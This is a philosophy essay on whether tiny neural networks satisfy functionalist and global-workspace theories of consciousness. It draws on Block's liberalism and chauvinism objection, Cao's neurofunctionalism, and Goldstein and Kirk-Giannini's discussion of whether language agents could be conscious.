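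However, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a machine that assembles an exact duplicate of you from inanimate parts. They think the duplicate would be conscious, even though its brain has never learned anything. They use the case to show that a workspace doesn't need training, but it counts equally against requiring a history for representation. Some mental states do depend on history. Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) that a newly made duplicate of someone who remembers his bar mitzvah doesn't remember having one, because it never had one. But it is much harder to believe that a duplicate of someone with a headache would feel nothing.

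Requiring thought looks more promising. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini follow Chalmers in counting judging and wondering as thinking, along with believing and desiring, and a six-unit network doesn't wonder about anything. A theorist might turn this into a condition by requiring that a thinker can combine its ideas freely. The ten-unit network passes a simple version of that test because its two colours and two shapes make only four combinations. It can hold any of them, including a red circle, even though circles in its surroundings are usually green. Requiring many ideas would exclude the network, but that is partly a requirement about size, and the theorist would need to explain why four ideas are too few.

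A basic requirement of agency is also easy to meet. The network in the five-neuron workspace sketch moves a robotic limb in response to what it detects. A stricter account might require an agent to choose actions by their expected results and learn from mistakes. Suppose a robot has one unit that predicts a reward of 0.7 for reaching out and another that predicts 0.2 for waiting, and two action units compete so that the action with the higher prediction is selected. After each attempt, the network moves the prediction halfway towards the actual reward. If reaching out brings no reward, its prediction falls to 0.35 and then to 0.175, so after two failures the robot waits. A person planning a career does far more than this, but someone who could no longer plan beyond the next moment would presumably still have experiences, so it is hard to justify requiring much more.

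The idea of a point of view comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who drew on Merker's work. On one version, a creature has a point of view if it systematically distinguishes changes that its own actions cause from changes that happen anyway. Suppose a robot turns its camera 10 degrees to the right, which shifts the image 10 degrees to the left. A single unit can add the turn to the shift, counting movement to the left as negative:

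| Camera turn | Image shift | Sum | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 0 | The robot caused the whole shift |
| 0 | −10 | −10 | Something else moved |
| 10 | −4 | 6 | The robot and something else both moved |

A tiny network can have a point of view if having one requires only this, but not if it requires a detailed model of oneself as a creature in a world. A theorist who requires such a model has to say how detailed it must be.

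Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that none of the four candidates rules out consciousness in *language agents*, which are programs that use a large language model to reason about observations, beliefs, desires and plans stored as text. Their main example is the agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Those agents put everything into a single memory, so nothing has to compete for entry, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that workspace theory implies they are conscious. They describe a variant with separate modules for perception, beliefs, and desires and plans, in which only 50 items at a time can compete for the workspace. They think this variant would be easy to build and would be conscious if workspace theory is true. In their view, such agents can represent and think because they have beliefs and desires. The agents also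 act on their plans, and a programmer could give them a point of view by having them keep a list of the changes they cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says there is little work on consciousness in such agents. It also says the argument can run in reverse, since anyone who finds conscious language agents implausible should count that as evidence against workspace theory.

The standard for X has to be the same for small networks and larger systems. A list of changes that a system has caused is no more sophisticated than the unit that compares the camera's turn with the image's shift. If such a list is enough for a point of view, requiring a point of view doesn't exclude small networks. If it isn't, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have yet to show that language agents could easily have one. The same problem arises for agency. They need a standard that language agents could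 easily meet but small networks couldn't. Thought is most likely to provide one, because a language model can draw a vast range of inferences and ten units can't, but they don't say how wide the range has to be.

### Do simple theories always have small instances?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's point about the simplicity of good theories helps to explain why critics keep finding small networks. It doesn't mean that they always will, because a theory's requirements can be simple to state but hard to meet, as with the condition about storing 100 signals.

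Functional theories of consciousness are vulnerable to the small network argument because they tend to describe how a system's parts connect and say much less about what each part must be able to do. Someone building a small global workspace, for instance, can keep the connections and make each part as simple as possible. A theorist could make that harder by requiring specific abilities as well as connections. But the more demanding these requirements are, the more likely it is that infants or people with brain damage don't meet them.

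A simple theory can also be right about small cases that seem absurd. According to Newton's theory of gravity, two pebbles attract each other, although nobody has ever felt the attraction. This didn't count against the theory, and in the 1790s Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in a laboratory. A workspace theorist could compare the six-unit network to the pebbles, but she has no experiment like Cavendish's, so she has to rely more on the simplicity of her theory.

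### Too many minds or too few

Philosophers had worried about functional definitions that are too easy to satisfy long before 2007. Block calls a theory *liberal* if it attributes mental states to things that don't have them, and *chauvinist* if it denies them to things that do. He argues that every version of functionalism is either liberal or chauvinist.

Block's simplest example is close to a small network argument. Suppose pain is the state that skin damage causes and that makes a creature worry and say "ouch", and worry is the state that makes it wrinkle its brow. A functionalist definition has to explain "pain" and "worry" without using either word, so it requires only two internal states with these causes and effects. He points out that someone could easily build a machine that has artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "ouch" and two such states, but no pain. Two units would be enough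 for the two states.

Nobody defends a theory of pain that crude. To show what a more serious one might look like, he describes a machine that sells Coke for ten cents:

| Coin inserted | If nothing is owed to the customer | If the customer has already paid a nickel |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel (5 cents) | Remembers the nickel | Gives a Coke and resets |
| Dime (10 cents) | Gives a Coke | Gives a Coke and a nickel and resets |

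Three on–off units can run this machine, plus two that detect coins. Let *n* be 1 when the customer inserts a nickel, *d* be 1 when the customer inserts a dime, and *m* be 1 when the machine remembers a nickel. The Coke unit, *c*, turns on if *n* + 2*d* + *m* is above 1.5, and the change unit turns on if *d* + *m* is above 1.5. The memory unit then turns on if *n* + *m* − 2*c* is above 0.5. Functionalists don't believe that the machine wants a dime until someone pays a nickel and then wants another nickel, though with a little imagination we could describe it that way. As Block explains, their theory makes the same kind of claim about a much more complex table, and the small network argument is about how much more complex that table has to be.

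Block's best-known example involves a much larger system. Suppose that an enormous version of this table describes how your brain responds to every possible input in every possible state, and a billion people in China carry it out for an hour. Each has a two-way radio and one very simple task, such as sending a certain signal to an artificial body when a certain input arrives and satellites overhead display the letter G. Together they react as you would, so the whole system has your functional organisation. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be this system, beyond what the billion people experience.

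He doesn't rely on that reaction alone. He notes that it also seems implausible that a brain could have experiences, and that we accept that it does only because we know we have both brains and experiences. His principle is that we shouldn't accept a doctrine with an absurd conclusion if we have no independent reason to believe the conclusion, can't explain the absurdity away, and have no good reason to believe the doctrine. Applied to small networks, this principle counts against the claim that having any workspace at all is enough for consciousness, but not against using workspace theory to explain masking in people.

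The small network argument adds to Block's case because it applies to theories that scientists actually propose and uses networks that an engineer could build. Block, if pressed, claims only that his system is possible in principle. His system also behaves like a person, so he has to explain why its screams and winces aren't evidence of pain. He replies that its designers made it to mimic us. The six-unit network needs no such explanation because it doesn't behave like a person.

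A functionalist can reply to the small network argument that six units lack most of what a human brain does, and require a more detailed functional role for consciousness. She can't give this reply to Block, because the system in his example already has all the detail. She must either accept that it is conscious or give up the claim that filling the role is sufficient for consciousness. If the small network argument forces her to make the role more demanding, it also brings the role closer to the one in Block's example.

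A rule added to exclude awkward cases can also exclude creatures that do feel pain. Hilary Putnam, who proposed that pain is a functional state, stipulated that a creature that feels pain can't be made of parts that have the same kind of organisation themselves, because he wanted to avoid treating a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain. Block imagines tiny people who use spaceships the size of electrons and protons to imitate ordinary matter. If you ate food made of this matter for years, your body would come to be made of it, but Block thinks you would still feel pain. Even a more careful version of Putnam's rule would then wrongly imply that you couldn't.

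Functionalists can avoid excessive liberalism by defining mental states by a detailed scientific psychology instead of everyday beliefs about the mind. Block thinks this leads to chauvinism, because Martians with a very different psychology might still have experiences. Doerig and colleagues' dilemma between tiny networks and other systems is very similar.

The dilemma leaves open the possibility that there is a right level of detail. A human brain is far more complex than a six-unit network, and some functional condition between the two might include octopuses and Martians but exclude every network in the 2007 article. We may have good reason to exclude a six-unit network even if we can't find the exact boundary. But a theorist who takes this position admits that she hasn't yet stated a sufficient condition, so she accepts the weak conclusion.

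### Roles that only brains can fill

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note one exception to the pattern, *neurofunctionalism*. This is the view that the functional roles in human cognition are so rich that only human brains can fill them. They cite Rosa Cao's *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) as a recent defence.

Cao argues that neurons do much more than switch on and off, which makes them harder to replace with other devices. Brain cells also communicate through chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue, such as nitric oxide. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, carries signals as well. Astrocytes, which are not neurons, help to regulate the connections between neurons, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. A replacement would have to do all these jobs together and at the right speed. Simulating them might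 not be practical, since simulating even a fraction of a millisecond of the interaction between two proteins takes an enormous amount of computation. It may therefore be physically impossible for anything very unlike a brain to have the brain's functional organisation.

On Cao's view, biology matters only because nothing else can do the same job, so the view still counts as functionalism. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, distinguishes it from the view that biology matters in its own right. Block has more recently argued that biology contributes something to consciousness that isn't functional.

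Neurofunctionalism easily excludes the six-unit workspace, whose units only add up numbers. It probably excludes a few living neurons too. Cao points out that neurons grown in a dish develop unusual sets of receptors, because they lack their normal exposure to growth factors, and that they can't survive without supporting cells. Neurons taken out of the brain no longer play the roles they played inside it, so the theorist can exclude them on the basis of neuroscience rather than intuitions about small networks.

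The drawback is chauvinism, and Cao accepts that a very fine-grained functionalism tends toward it. If human pain depends on exactly how human cells exchange chemicals, an octopus whose cells do this differently can't have the same state, however much an injury seems to distress it. A neurofunctionalist could say that the octopus has a similar state, but would have to explain how similar it must be to involve experience. People's brains also differ in their details, so the theorist has to ignore those differences and then justify treating other details as essential.

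Cao's argument doesn't provide that reason, because Cao asks whether something other than a brain could have the brain's functional organisation, and takes no position on whether the same organisation guarantees the same experience. Cao is also open to machines reproducing quite specific abilities in restricted conditions. If consciousness depends on one such ability, as workspace theorists think, machines might reproduce that ability without copying the rest of the brain. So neurofunctionalism can exclude small networks only with evidence that experience depends on the brain's fine details.

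Pelczar defends a view near the opposite, very liberal end of functionalism. On this view, anything whose outputs depend on its inputs in the same way as a human brain's has the same kind of mind, whatever happens in between. One test case is a computer that controls a human body by looking up each sensory input in a huge set of spreadsheets, which list how to move and which sheet to open next. Ten on–off inputs allow 1,024 combinations at each step, so covering three steps takes more than a billion rows. Six units can't reproduce what such a system does, let alone what a person does, so even this view doesn't imply that the six-unit network has a mind like ours. But it takes the human brain as its standard and leaves open how far a system can depart from that standard and still have any experiences.

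### How serious is the gap?

Good theories are often incomplete. Doctors knew that a bacterium causes tuberculosis before they could explain why many infected people never fall ill. The bacterium isn't sufficient for the disease, but nobody concluded that doctors had missed the main cause. Doerig and colleagues likewise allow a theory of consciousness to be incomplete, provided that its proposed mechanism explains enough of the difference between conscious and unconscious processing.

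How much a workspace explains depends on which cases one compares. Suppose a content is conscious exactly when it is in a workspace and the system also has X. Healthy adults who are awake all have X, so among them the workspace explains every difference between seen and unseen stimuli. But if a person and a six-unit network each have a content in their workspace, and only the person's is conscious, X explains the whole difference. Leaving X unspecified is therefore an ordinary gap in workspace theory for research on masking, but X is the most important part of the theory for a biologist who wants to know whether bees are conscious.

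This gap is also harder to fill than the gap about tuberculosis. Researchers could compare infected people who fell ill with infected people who stayed healthy to find what distinguished them, but nobody can sort small networks into conscious and unconscious ones to look for X. Experiments on people can still count against a candidate for X. If someone could no longer distinguish changes she caused from other changes, but could still describe what she saw, then a point of view in that sense wouldn't be necessary for experience. But passing every such test wouldn't show that the candidate and a workspace are together enough for experience.

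Like a threshold for size or complexity, a candidate for X needs some support besides the fact that it excludes small networks. It could get that support by helping to explain why experiences feel as they do, which Albantakis expects of a complete theory in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*. A point of view is a good candidate by this standard, because it might help to explain why the world doesn't seem to move whenever we move our eyes. But even a single unit can have a point of view in the simplest form. Wide-ranging thought excludes small networks much more effectively, though it explains less about seeing red or having a toothache, which don't seem to require much thought.

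Some philosophers will object that none of the candidates explains why there is any experience at all. That objection doesn't depend on small networks. If it is sound, it applies just as much to the complete functional organisation of a human brain.
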